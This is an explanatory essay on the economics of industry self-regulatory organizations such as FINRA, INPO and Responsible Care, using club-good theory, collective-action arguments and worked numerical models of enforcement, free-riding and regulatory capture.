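# Self-regulatory organizations: industry oversight that members pay for and run

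## What is a self-regulatory organization, and why call it a club?

A stockbroker in the United States generally must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that examines its members and writes rules for them, to do business with the public. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) regularly inspects US nuclear plants with teams that include engineers on loan from other utilities, although no law requires plant owners to join. In both cases, the inspected firms pay most of the cost.

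FINRA and INPO are self-regulatory organizations (SROs). An SRO is a private body, funded by the firms in an industry, that sets rules or standards for those firms and checks whether they follow them. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* uses the term more narrowly, for stock exchanges, securities associations and clearing agencies (which settle trades). These register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets. The broad sense is more useful here because it includes bodies like INPO, which no securities statute mentions.

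### Three kinds of SRO

FINRA is a supervised SRO because its powers rest on a statute and a government agency can review its rules and penalties. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, a registered broker may not trade most securities unless it belongs to a registered securities association. This requirement doesn't apply to brokers that trade only on an exchange they belong to, and the SEC can exempt others. FINRA was the only such association when the Heritage Foundation (2017) described the system, so expulsion put most brokers out of business. In testimony to a House committee, FINRA (2023) traced the arrangement to two laws of the 1930s, in which Congress created the SEC but chose to keep and strengthen existing self-regulation.

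INPO is a second kind of SRO, one that is voluntary but that companies face strong pressure to join. Utilities founded it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, explains that every nuclear operator is legally required to comply with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, but that INPO membership is optional. Every US utility with a nuclear plant has still joined, and insurers consult INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. If a member ignores its findings, INPO can bypass the chief executive and go to the board, and can eventually suspend the membership, according to the NRC. Suspension does not by itself revoke the plant's license.

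The voluntary nature of participation is most visible among newcomers. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors was in INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Most firms now exploring reactors have never built one, so it is too early to conclude that the others are refusing to join.

The loosest kind is a trade association's code of conduct. A well-known example is the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which national industry associations in 50 countries back, according to *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013). Such codes vary widely in whether anyone checks that signatories keep them, and a code without any checking is not really an SRO. Prakash and Potoski accept in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, an earlier book on corporate environmental programs, that some have been little more than public relations.

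### Four types of good

The type of good that firms are buying helps explain why they pay for self-regulation. Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others. It is excludable if the supplier has both the legal right and a practical way to keep people from using it. A good can have both properties, either one, or neither, which gives four types.

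| | Non-payers can be kept out | Non-payers cannot be kept out |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Private good: a sandwich | Common-pool resource: an ocean fishery |
| **Many people can use it at once** | Club good: a members' swimming pool | Public good: national defense |

Few real goods fit neatly into one cell. An extra driver inconveniences no one on an empty road but does on a busy one, and once the road is full, no car can get on until another leaves. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) uses the road to make the point that most shared goods eventually become crowded. A club good is therefore one that many people can use at once, at least until it becomes crowded, and that the supplier can stop non-payers from using.

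When a supplier cannot exclude anyone from a good, people can free-ride by enjoying the benefit of others' contributions without contributing. The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that each person has a selfish reason to understate how much he wants a shared good, in the hope that others will pay for it. Marciano (2021) recounts in *James Buchanan* that Samuelson took this as a case for government provision.

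A related idea is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the activity that caused it. Factory smoke is the textbook case. A reactor accident would impose costs on everybody downwind. Externalities can also fall on competitors. A broker whose fraud makes savers wary of all brokers harms firms that did nothing wrong.

### Buchanan's theory of clubs

James Buchanan, an American economist who later won the Nobel prize, thought Samuelson's two extremes left out most of ordinary life. In "An Economic Theory of Clubs", published in *Economica* in 1965, he called a theory of cooperative membership one of the "missing links" between private and public goods. He observed that European hotels had more shared bathrooms than American ones, and that people in poorer districts organized communal swimming while those in rich districts bought their own pools. Economic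 factors evidently determined how many people shared a good.

The pool's would-be owners must decide how large a pool to build and how many members to admit, and each decision depends on the other. Adding members lowers each member's bill but makes the pool more crowded, and building a larger pool relieves the crowding but costs more. Buchanan's contribution was to solve for both together.

The same reasoning works for an inspectorate. Suppose one costs 60 a year to run, in whatever unit one likes, and *n* member firms split the bill equally. Each pays 60/*n*. Suppose too that crowding costs each member 0.6*n*, because inspectors with more sites to cover visit less often and know each site less well. The yearly cost per member is then

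60/*n* + 0.6*n*.

A firm on its own would bear 60.6. Each firm would bear 15 in a group of five, 12 in a group of ten, and 15 again in a group of twenty. The burden per member is lowest where the derivative, −60/*n*² + 0.6, equals zero. This happens when *n*² is 100, so the best size is ten, at which each member bears 6 in dues and 6 in crowding. The tenth firm's arrival saves each existing member about 0.67 in dues and adds 0.60 in crowding. An eleventh would save each member only about 0.55 in dues and still add 0.60 in crowding, so the members would turn it away.

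So far, the inspectorate's quality has been fixed. Suppose the firms could instead have a much more thorough one for 240 a year, with crowding as before. The best size doubles to twenty members, and the cost per member doubles to 24. Firms will prefer this inspectorate only if each values the better inspections at more than the extra 12. This calculation leaves out what the better inspections are worth to people who live next to the plant.

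Buchanan's larger purpose was to show that people could often supply shared goods without the state, and he thought the size of the group decided whether they would. In a large group, each person free-rides because nothing he does will change how the others behave. In a small one, people watch each other and adjust, so they may cooperate. The two American cases fit this, though two cases are weak evidence. INPO has 22 members, and no law requires them to join. FINRA, where membership is compulsory, has more than 3,250 member firms, according to its *Serving Investors and Members* (2024).

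### Where SROs depart from the model

A swimming club can choose its own size, but FINRA and INPO can't simply stop growing at the size that is cheapest for their members. The U.S. Code requires a registered securities association such as FINRA to let any registered broker join unless the law disqualifies that broker. INPO may refuse firms, but it has strong reason to include them because an accident at a plant outside its system would damage the plants inside it.

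Potoski and Prakash identify a deeper difference in the environmental programs they study. Buchanan's swimmers pay dues and get a pool. A company in a "green club" produces something for other people, such as cleaner air, and in return it may use the program's name with customers, lenders and regulators. The name is the club good because only participants may use it and one firm's use doesn't reduce another's. Most of the cost of membership comes from meeting the standards, and any fee to the organizers is minor. Extra members can even make the name more valuable, since a program with many participants is better known, but this gain shrinks as membership grows. If every firm in an industry uses the name, customers can no longer use it to identify the better firms.

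INPO mixes the two models. The NRC puts INPO's operating budget at about $110 million, most of it from dues that depend on how many sites and reactors a member has. That is roughly $5 million per member on average. Members also lend staff for 18 to 24 months at a time, supplied an estimated 650 people for short assignments in 2025, and are expected to fix whatever the inspectors find. Those fixes may well be the largest of members' costs, and they are the one that stands to benefit people outside the industry.

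### What an SRO can withhold, and what it cannot

"Oversight" sounds like a single service. It is really a bundle, and the parts behave differently.

An SRO can reserve some benefits for its members. The clearest example is the right to trade. Another is certification. Only participants can use the name of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that had 250,000 participating facilities in 155 countries by 2010. Shared incident reports come closest to the textbook club good. When one nuclear plant tells INPO about an equipment failure, every other member can learn from the report without making it less useful to the rest.

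INPO rates each utility with a written evaluation and an overall numerical score. Members may not share these outside their own organizations, and plant-specific results do not circulate among the members. So a rating is excludable, but it is closer to a private good that the common budget pays for, like a lesson with the swimming club's coach.

How much an SRO can withhold depends partly on law and choice. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) sets out the view of the political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom that excludability comes in degrees and depends on the technology and institutions of the day. Buchanan's 1968 chapter *Which Goods Should Be Public?*, hosted online by Econlib, gives the example of hunting land, which is open to anyone with a gun if landowners cannot prosecute poachers, but which owners can charge for if the law changes. Congress similarly made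 securities trading excludable when it tied the right to trade to membership. INPO's members agreed to keep their inspection results confidential, though they have also chosen to share some information. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, receives copies of the evaluations, and the NRC uses operating data that INPO collects.

Outsiders receive other benefits in the bundle whatever the members decide. If inspections make accidents rarer, a family living beside a reactor is safer without having paid INPO anything. If inspections reassure the public about nuclear power, a reactor company that never joined will find it easier to get a plant approved. An accident can likewise hurt operators that had no part in it. Camacho notes that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan dampened hopes of a nuclear revival in the United States and hastened Germany's exit from nuclear power.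 Safety and confidence of this sort are public goods, at least for everyone the industry affects.

Buchanan's closest parallel is vaccination. In Econlib's text, he describes a shot against a communicable disease as a good that protects the person who gets it and gives some protection to everybody that person might have infected. People get vaccinated to protect themselves and don't consider the benefit to others when deciding, so too few people may get vaccinated.

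In principle, the beneficiaries could pay for more oversight. Buchanan was hopeful about bargains of this kind. If Jones's activity hurts Smith by more than Jones gains from it, Smith can offer Jones enough to stop, and both are better off. Such a bargain is much harder to picture among the hundreds of thousands of people who might live near a plant, or the millions who hold a brokerage account, because each would do best to let the others pay. Buchanan himself conceded that some state action was unavoidable when this large-group problem arose.

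An SRO therefore sells its members a club good and may produce a public good as a by-product. How much public good it produces depends partly on how closely members' own losses from a failure match everyone else's. A utility loses its reactor in a meltdown, so it has its own reason to prevent one, but a broker that overcharges a customer keeps the money unless it is caught.

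## Why would rival firms pay to be inspected?

A utility has its own reason to prevent an accident at its reactor, but it needs another reason to help pay for inspections of other companies' reactors. Firms have four main motives for joining a self-regulatory organization. One firm's failure can damage the whole industry's reputation. An industry that polices itself may avoid stricter laws. Members may pay less for insurance or fare better in court, and customers may value a certificate. Every firm in the industry usually benefits from a better reputation and lighter regulation, whether or not it pays, so these organizations are hard to sustain.

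### Shared reputation

Firms in an industry have a shared reputation when customers, voters and regulators tend to blame all of them for one firm's failure, often because outsiders can't tell careful firms from careless ones. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, quote INPO's founding chairman on what utilities learned from Three Mile Island: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

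Barnett and King measured how accidents in the US chemical industry affected the share prices of other firms with chemical operations. They tracked those prices for five days after each of 92 accidents that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. In the five years after it, the loss was about 1.1%. After the industry launched Responsible Care, the loss was negligible.

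This could have happened without the plants becoming safer. Responsible Care began with community outreach, including thousands of plant tours, and the trade association spent millions on advertising, so investors may have come to expect less public anger after an accident. The study also compares one industry before and after a change, so something else could have calmed investors, although Barnett and King found no sign that fading memories of Bhopal explained the result. Members' share prices were no better protected than those of non-members, so firms that stayed out shared whatever benefit the program brought.

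A more recent case is Volkswagen, which regulators caught cheating on emissions tests in 2015. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimate that the scandal cut the annual sales of other German carmakers by 34.6%. In an earlier version, Bachmann and colleagues put the loss in the United States at about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. They also found that some buyers who abandoned Volkswagen switched to these rivals, which offset part of the damage. A scandal at one firm can therefore both win and lose customers for its competitors, and shared reputation gives them a reason to join a self-regulatory organization only when the losses are larger.

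### Ten firms and an inspector

Suppose an industry has ten equal firms. Inspecting a firm costs it 3 a year and cuts its yearly risk of an accident from 10% to 5%. An accident costs the firm that has it 20 and each of the other nine firms 10.

A firm that arranged an inspection on its own would reduce its expected loss by 1 (5% of 20). The inspection would cost it 3, so it declines. But the inspection would also save each of the other nine firms 0.5 (5% of 10), or 4.5 in total, so it would be worth 5.5 to the industry as a whole.

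If all ten firms join a club that inspects everyone, each gains 1 from its own inspection and 4.5 from the other nine. Each firm pays 3 for a total benefit of 5.5, which leaves it 2.5 better off than with no club.

Suppose one firm quits. It saves the 3 and loses only 1, because the other nine inspections still protect it. Quitting leaves it 2 better off, and every other member has the same incentive. If they all quit, the club disappears and each firm is 2.5 worse off than when all were members. To prevent this, the club needs a members-only benefit worth more than 2, such as a license or a certificate.

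### Olson on small groups and selective incentives

The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), where he argued that a shared interest is not in itself a reason to contribute. His dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson 2008) gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. A farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organization that lobbies for the tariff, and his dues alone are very unlikely to decide whether it is adopted.

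Olson held that either of two conditions can overcome the problem. The first is that the group is small. In a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of anything it does for the group, compared with a millionth in a group of a million. Like Buchanan, Olson thought that members of a small group could also adjust to one another, so ten firms might each agree to be inspected if the others do.

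The other condition is what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether someone has contributed, such as a members-only benefit. Labor unions have often made membership a condition of employment. Some farm organizations deduct their dues from the rebates that farm cooperatives pay. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer certification, referrals and insurance. FINRA's selective incentive is the right to trade, which is far stronger than most.

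A firm with more to lose than the others may pay for inspection even if no other firm does. Suppose an accident would cost one of the ten firms 70 instead of 20. Inspection would then save that firm 3.5 a year, which is more than the 3 it would pay, and the other nine would each gain 0.5 for nothing. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small". It suggests that the firms with the most to lose will usually found a club and pay more than their share of the cost.

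### Heading off regulation

The threat of a new law can also bring firms together. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modeled this threat as a three-step contest. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether organizing politically is worth the effort. If they organize, both sides lobby and the government sets a binding rule. Firms that look ahead may cut just enough pollution to keep consumers from organizing.

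If a law would be worth 25 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 10, voluntary measures worth 15 are enough to dissuade them from campaigning. If the campaign would cost only 4, firms must offer measures worth 21. The easier it is for the public to organize, the more self-regulation it should get. Consistent with this, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found that firms reduced toxic releases more in US states where conservation groups had more members. Consumers get weaker protection than the law would have given them, but they avoid the cost of fighting for it, and in the model both consumers and firms can benefit.

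A law normally applies to a whole industry, so when a self-regulatory organization prevents one, firms that didn't join also benefit. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, by Dawson and Segerson, analyzes an industry that faces an emissions tax unless it meets a target voluntarily. It finds that some firms still have reason to join and meet the target while the rest free-ride. The industry as a whole prefers this to the tax, although it doesn't reduce emissions at the lowest possible cost.

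Regulators can turn this motive into a members-only benefit by treating members more gently. Potoski and Prakash cite research on the 33/50 program, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to reduce toxic emissions. The agency promised participants no special treatment, yet its inspection rate fell by 6.6% for them and rose by 8% for other firms. However, Nash found that the government-run programs with the greatest regulatory benefits tend to have the fewest members.

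Fear of regulation is the motive most likely to produce an ineffective program, because a program can calm legislators without changing what firms do. But Potoski and Prakash point out that the wish to avoid regulation can't explain the programs that activist groups set up, and that a program started for cynical reasons may become more serious over time.

### Insurance and liability

After Bhopal, insurers became wary of the whole chemical industry. According to a 1985 trade report quoted by Barnett and King, underwriters were ready to treat even harmless chemical operations as equally dangerous. A club that could show insurers which firms were careful would have had something valuable to sell. Nuclear operators have such an arrangement with their insurers.

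Membership can also help a firm in court. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, explains that a company can cite the practices it shares with its peers as evidence of due diligence, even if its environmental record is worse than theirs. This protection is most valuable to the firms most likely to be sued, so unless the organization screens applicants, it may attract the worst performers (adverse selection), and once inside they have less reason to improve (moral hazard).

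The ten-firm example shows how much an insurer could contribute. If the insurer covers only a firm's own loss of 20, each inspection saves it 1 a year in expected claims, so it can't afford a discount worth more than 2. Suppose an accident also injures neighbors, who can sue for an average of 60, and the insurer covers these claims too. Each inspection then saves the insurer another 3 a year, and it can offer a discount large enough to keep firms in the club. Insurance is therefore a much stronger motive where the law makes firms pay for the harm they do to outsiders.

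### A certificate that customers value

Customers have little reason to believe a firm that merely says it is careful. Potoski and Prakash argue in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* that joining a club lets a firm use the club's good name, which it couldn't do if it did the same things alone. Customers may trust the club more because its rules are harder to change than one company's policy.

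Membership can attract some customers. Potoski and Prakash's review describes an experiment in which women were more likely to buy clothes when they learned that the makers belonged to a program to reduce water pollution. The information had no effect on men or on shoppers at outlet stores.

Barnett and King set out the conditions a certificate must meet to separate good firms from bad ones. Joining must be worth the expense for good performers but not for poor ones. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance. Customers or others must be able to reward or punish firms individually. Responsible Care began without outside auditors, which may be why its members' share prices got no special protection.

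Safety is often hard to sell in this way because the people at risk are not the customers. A manufacturer that buys solvent may care about its purity and price, while an explosion would endanger families near the plant that makes it. Those families would value the certificate most, but they don't buy the solvent, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

### How clubs survive free-riding

Lenox sorts firms by whether they join a program and whether they improve. Leaders do both. Laggards join for legitimacy but don't meet the standards. Free riders do neither, and loners improve without joining, sometimes because membership would associate them with worse firms. In the chemical industry, the leaders tended to be large companies that focused on chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont. Lenox thinks the industry's Responsible Care program would probably have collapsed without them.

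Firms might stay in a self-regulatory organization because they want a members-only benefit or because they fear it will fail without them. Lenox's study, *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006), compared these explanations using ten years of data on chemical firms. The evidence fitted the second explanation, as firms appeared to take part to preserve an institution that benefited the industry generally.

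This differs from the ten-firm example, in which a club without a members-only benefit collapses, because that example assumes the other nine firms carry on when one quits. If one firm's exit would end the club, that firm would lose 5.5 by quitting instead of 1, so it would stay.

Among equal firms, fear that the club will collapse can keep only some of them in it. In a club of *k* members, each member's net gain is 0.5*k* − 2.5. If one firm leaves a club of ten, the other nine still gain 2 each, so they have no reason to disband and the firm risks nothing by leaving. The same is true in a club of seven, where the remaining six would still gain 0.5 each. The threat of collapse becomes believable only at six members, because the remaining five would merely break even and might disband. The result is a club of six that gain 0.5 each and four free riders that gain 3 each. Losing a single large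 firm, however, may be enough to end the club, which may explain why Dow and DuPont stayed while many smaller firms did not take part.

Leaders can also try to remove the laggards, but they have few ways to do it. US antitrust law restricts collective boycotts, fines may raise antitrust concerns, and a member can escape most other penalties by resigning. This leaves expulsion as the main sanction. Lenox reports that, in a comparison of four trade-association programs, those that had expelled members were better at avoiding an influx of poor performers. Andrew King reaches a similar view in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, attributing success to impartial checks and to pressure from governments or activist groups.

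### The Green Clubs model

These accounts explain why a club forms, but not how large it will grow or whether that size is good for anyone else. In *Green Clubs* (2010), which shares its title with Potoski and Prakash's review, van 't Veld and Kotchen addressed both questions by combining Buchanan's theory of clubs with the theory of public goods.

In their model, identical firms each make one unit of a product and can make it in a cleaner way at extra cost. Some consumers would pay more for the clean version, but they can't recognize it without the club's label. A member's profit is therefore the higher price it can charge, minus the extra cost of clean production, minus its share of the cost of running the club:

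profit per member = *f*(*θ*) − *αθ* − *c*(*n*).

Here *θ* is the strictness of the club's standard, *f*(*θ*) is the most a buyer will pay for the label, *α* is the cost per unit of strictness and *n* is the number of members. As in Buchanan's clubs, the cost per member, *c*(*n*), first falls and then rises as the club grows. For simplicity, Van 't Veld and Kotchen treat crowding as a cost, but they explain that the results would be much the same if a common label instead lost some of its appeal to buyers. Cleaner production also provides a public good.

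A new member therefore ignores two effects of joining. It crowds the existing members, which tends to make an open club too large. It also adds to the public benefit without being paid for it, which tends to make the club too small.

The inspectorate that costs each member 60/*n* + 0.6*n* a year can illustrate both effects. Hold the standard fixed, and suppose the label earns each member 15 a year after the extra cost of clean production. With ten members, each makes a profit of 3. If anyone may join, firms keep entering until there are twenty members and the profit is zero. Whether twenty is too many depends on what each member's cleaner production is worth to the public:

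- If it is worth nothing, twenty is too many. The total gain is greatest with twelve or thirteen members.
- If it is worth 9, twenty is exactly right, because the two effects cancel out.
- If it is worth more than 9, twenty is too few.

The outcome also depends on who sponsors the club.

| Sponsor | What it tries to maximize | Resulting club |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, if it may turn firms away | Profit per member | The cheapest size per member, which is too small for society |
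| Environmental group | Total public benefit | As large as it can be while members break even |
| Government that must admit every firm that meets the standard | Everyone's welfare | The same as the environmental group's |
| Government that can also tax or subsidize membership | Everyone's welfare | The best size and standard for society |

An industry sponsor in the example would stop at ten members. If antitrust law forced it to admit everyone, entry would eliminate the profit and the industry would have no reason to start a club. A government that must admit everyone would lose the profit too, so it can only pursue the public benefit, as an environmental group would.

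In the example, the industry's club of ten is worth 30 to its members, while the open club of twenty is worth nothing to its own. If each member adds less than 3 to the public benefit, society does better with the small, exclusive club, and the government might sensibly exempt it from antitrust rules. If each adds more than 3, the open club is better. Sponsors would also choose different standards, so the real comparison depends on how strict each club is as well as on its size.

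The model fits an eco-label better than it fits INPO. It assumes that firms are identical, that there is only one club, and that the only private reward is a higher price. It leaves out shared reputation and avoided regulation.

The basic version also assumes that the club detects every violation. Van 't Veld and Kotchen relax this by supposing that the club catches a cheating member with probability *q* each year and expels it for good. A member then complies only if its yearly profit from honest membership is at least

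(1 − *δ*)(1 − *q*)/*q* × the yearly cost of complying,

where *δ* is the value today of one unit of profit next year. If *δ* is 0.9 and the club catches half of all cheats, the profit must be at least 10% of the cost of complying. If the club catches only a fifth, it must be at least 40%. A club with weaker inspections needs more valuable membership, because expulsion deters only firms that have something to lose.

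Open entry undermines this deterrent by driving the profit from membership toward zero. Buyers who can't see expulsions have no reason to trust an open club unless it catches every cheat. If expulsions are visible, firms stop joining before the profit falls so low that members start to cheat, since a wave of expulsions would drive buyers away. An industry sponsor may then choose to inspect less thoroughly, even when better inspection costs no more, because this keeps the club small and profitable without formally excluding anyone.

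## How strict will a club be, and who gains?

An industry club may inspect lightly to stay small and profitable. It also has reason to be lax because members pay the whole cost of a stricter standard but receive only part of the benefit.

### Two standards

In the ten-firm industry described earlier, an accident costs the firm that has it 20 and each of the other nine firms 10, or 110 in all. Suppose the accident also costs neighbors and other outsiders 300, and that they can't sue. The club can choose between two standards. Standard A costs each firm 3 a year and leaves it with a 5% yearly risk of an accident. Standard B costs each firm 9 a year and leaves it with a 2% risk.

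Moving from A to B would save the industry 3.3 a year for each firm inspected (3% of 110) at an extra cost of 6, so the club stops at A. The same move would save society as a whole 12.3 (3% of 410), so society wants B. The government could impose B itself, but suppose this would cost each firm 12, because its inspectors know the industry less well. The expected yearly costs per firm inspected are then:

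| Arrangement | Cost of the standard | Industry's accident losses | Outsiders' accident losses | Total for the industry | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0 | 11 | 30 | 11 | 41 |
| Club applies A | 3 | 5.5 | 15 | 8.5 | 23.5 |
| Club applies B | 9 | 2.2 | 6 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Government imposes B | 12 | 2.2 | 6 | 14.2 | 20.2 |

The lax club still halves outsiders' losses, from 30 to 15. B would cost the industry slightly more than having no inspections (11.2 against 11), so firms acting purely in their own interest would not form a club if B were the only standard on offer. Without legal backing, outsiders who insist on B may therefore end up with no standard at all.

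A club with many standards to choose from faces the same problem. In van 't Veld and Kotchen's model of eco-labels, an industry club raises its standard until a little more strictness would cost members as much as it adds to the price buyers will pay. The club ignores the benefit to everyone else, so it picks the same standard whether that benefit is small or large. The ten firms would likewise stay at A if an accident cost outsiders 3,000.

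### Why brokers may prefer weak enforcement

Unsurprisingly, a club neglects neighbors, who don't buy anything from the industry. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) showed that a club may also serve its members' customers badly, even when the members compete with one another.

The model has customers, brokers, an SRO that the brokers control and, later, a government. A broker invests a customer's money, and the investment does well or badly. The customer can't see which, so the broker can report a bad result after a good one and keep the difference. The SRO can find out the truth, but each investigation costs money. It announces in advance how often it will investigate and what penalty it will impose, choosing both to maximize its members' combined profits.

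A customer can keep a broker honest with the threat of a penalty or with a success fee, paid when the broker reports a good result. The threat costs the customer little but works only if the SRO investigates often enough. The less the SRO investigates, the larger the success fee has to be.

*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) assigns numbers to the model. An investment returns either 200 or 20, so a broker who lies about a good result can pocket 180. If the SRO investigates 67% of bad reports, a risk-neutral broker who loses the 180 when caught gains 59 on average by lying, so a fee of 59 is enough to keep the broker honest. If it investigates only 32%, the fee must be 122. Brokers in the model dislike risk, so smaller fees are enough, but the fee still rises as investigations become less frequent. Competition doesn't push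 the fee down, because a customer who pays less knows that the broker now has a reason to lie. Weak enforcement therefore raises every broker's income without any agreement on prices.

The SRO still does some enforcement. As fees rise, customers with better alternatives invest elsewhere, so the SRO has to balance the size of the fee against the number of customers. If all customers had equally good alternatives, it could raise the fee until they gained nothing from investing.

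### The threat of government enforcement

DeMarzo and colleagues then added to their model a government that wants customers to do as well as possible. It can investigate brokers too, but at a higher cost than the SRO, because it knows less about the business. The SRO first chooses how often to investigate, and the government sees that choice before deciding whether to add investigations of its own.

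The payoffs below come from Van Koten and Ortmann's main version, in which an investigation costs the SRO 10 and the government 40. The first number in each cell is the brokers' profit and the second is the customers' gain.

| SRO investigates | Government adds none | Government adds 32% | Government adds 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 |
| 32% of bad reports | 17, 7 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 |
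| 67% of bad reports | 11, 13 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

Without the threat of government investigation, the SRO would investigate 32% of bad reports, and its member brokers would earn 17. If the government can also investigate, it would respond to that choice by adding another 32%, because this raises the customers' gain from 7 to 9. The brokers' profit would then fall to 10. If the SRO did nothing, the government would investigate 67%, leaving the brokers with 8. The SRO does best by investigating 67% itself, because the government then has no reason to add more and the brokers keep 11. The threat of government investigation alone raises the customers' gain from 7 to 13.

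The SRO does only as much as it must to keep the government out. An expensive, poorly informed government regulator is a weaker threat, so the SRO can do less. When Van Koten and Ortmann raised the government's cost per investigation from 40 to 55, the investigation rate the government would choose on its own fell from 67% to 54%. The SRO only had to match that lower rate, so brokers earned 14 and customers gained 11.

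Van Koten and Ortmann also tested the model on 168 people in Prague, half of whom played the SRO and half the government. In the first of ten rounds, fewer than half of the pairs typically reached the predicted outcome. By the last few rounds, 50–60% did, compared with the 11% that random choices among three options would produce. Those playing the government nearly always made the best reply, while those playing the SRO made more mistakes, since they had to anticipate that reply. Van Koten and Ortmann count this as a success for the model, but the support is fairly modest because the experiment was simpler than real regulation. The players could see all the payoffs, and the "government" could act whenever it liked, whereas a real one may need a new law, a budget and some political will.

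In the ten-firm industry, the club's choice between A and B depends on how likely government action is. Let *p* be the chance that stopping at A leads the government to take over and impose B, and suppose that adopting B voluntarily removes this risk. Stopping at A costs the industry 8.5 if the government does nothing and 14.2 if it acts, for an average of 8.5 + 5.7*p*. Adopting B voluntarily costs 11.2 either way, so the club does it only if *p* is above 2.7/5.7, or about 47%. A club with more standards to choose from might respond to a smaller threat with a smaller concession.

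*Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997), a survey for an encyclopedia of law and economics, cites case studies of advertising and commodity exchanges in which self-regulators became aggressive only when they thought a public agency might intervene. Ogus adds that self-regulators may not believe the threat if they think intervention would cost the government too much.

### Strict about newcomers

A club that is lenient with its members can still be very demanding of firms that want to join. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then uses it mainly for its own benefit, a pattern economists call capture.

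Stigler thought that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. He argued that an industry might prefer this to a cash subsidy because newcomers would arrive to share the subsidy until little was left for each firm, while a limit on entry protects existing firms. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new interstate licenses, yet the number of licensed carriers had been falling for decades.

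Stigler was writing about government agencies, which an industry has to win over. Ogus quotes the economist John Kay's remark that with self-regulation, capture "is there from the outset". An SRO that issues licenses can set the qualifications for its members' future competitors. Other rules can restrict competition less openly, such as bans on advertising, which make it harder for customers to compare prices. Most professional associations have at some time banned their members from advertising, calling it unethical.

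A rule can favor large firms even if it applies equally to everyone. Suppose every firm must pay 100 a year for an audit. The audit adds 0.10 to the unit cost of a firm that makes 1,000 units a year, and 2 to that of a firm that makes 50. If some small firms close and the price rises by 0.50, the large firm earns an extra 500 in revenue and pays 100 for the audit. The economist Sam Peltzman sees this effect even in rules that may do good overall. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples: drug-safety requirements, which established companies can afford more easily than small innovators, and the US banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks disappeared.

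Minimum standards can help customers. When buyers can't judge quality, they won't pay extra for it, and good sellers may leave the market. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Leland showed that a minimum standard can correct this in some markets, but that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high, because each increase shuts out some sellers and lets the rest charge more. In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed that a minimum standard may or may not be worth having, but disputed Leland's conclusion that licensing would always be desirable in one class of markets.

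*Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2022) models a profession in which some members sell a service they can't deliver. In the model, regulation that removes these charlatans is sure to benefit only the remaining professionals. Customers end up worse off because the loss of competition raises prices by more than the improvement in average quality is worth to them.

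In Leland's model the club sets too strict a standard for entry, and in DeMarzo's it polices its members too laxly. These results are compatible because entry standards mostly burden competitors, while policing burdens members. A club that looks after its members would therefore be strict about entry and lenient in policing, so a demanding entrance exam is poor evidence of demanding inspections.

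The evidence on whether entry barriers raise earnings is mixed. Licensed professionals may earn more because their training took longer, and researchers have to separate this from the effect of restricted competition. Studies surveyed by Ogus that tried to do so found strong signs of excess earnings among lawyers, dentists, dry cleaners and sellers of eyeglasses, but less conclusive results for architects and several medical professions. Some later events also don't fit capture theory. ProMarket, the publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, points out that the United States abolished many of its entry and price controls on airlines and trucking soon after Stigler wrote, and introduced extensive consumer and environmental rules that he had not predicted.

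Leland also assumes that a bad product can hurt only the customer. If a failure would injure neighbors too, a standard that is too high for customers may be about right for society. For example, excluding a careless chemical company might be worthwhile even if it raised the price of solvent.

### Expertise, speed and industry money

Ogus sets out the case for delegating regulation to an industry. The industry's experts know its practices and can write rules more cheaply than a legislature can. They can also monitor firms more cheaply, partly because firms are more open with people they trust. An SRO can change rules faster because its procedures tend to be less formal. The industry usually pays for the regulation instead of taxpayers.

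Congress had similar reasons for relying on SROs in the securities industry. According to the SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004), Congress thought that direct federal policing of brokers would be inefficient and far too expensive, and that trading was complex enough to need regulators who were close to it. SROs could also go further than the law by requiring members to follow "just and equitable principles of trade", a standard that covers unfair conduct even when it is legal.

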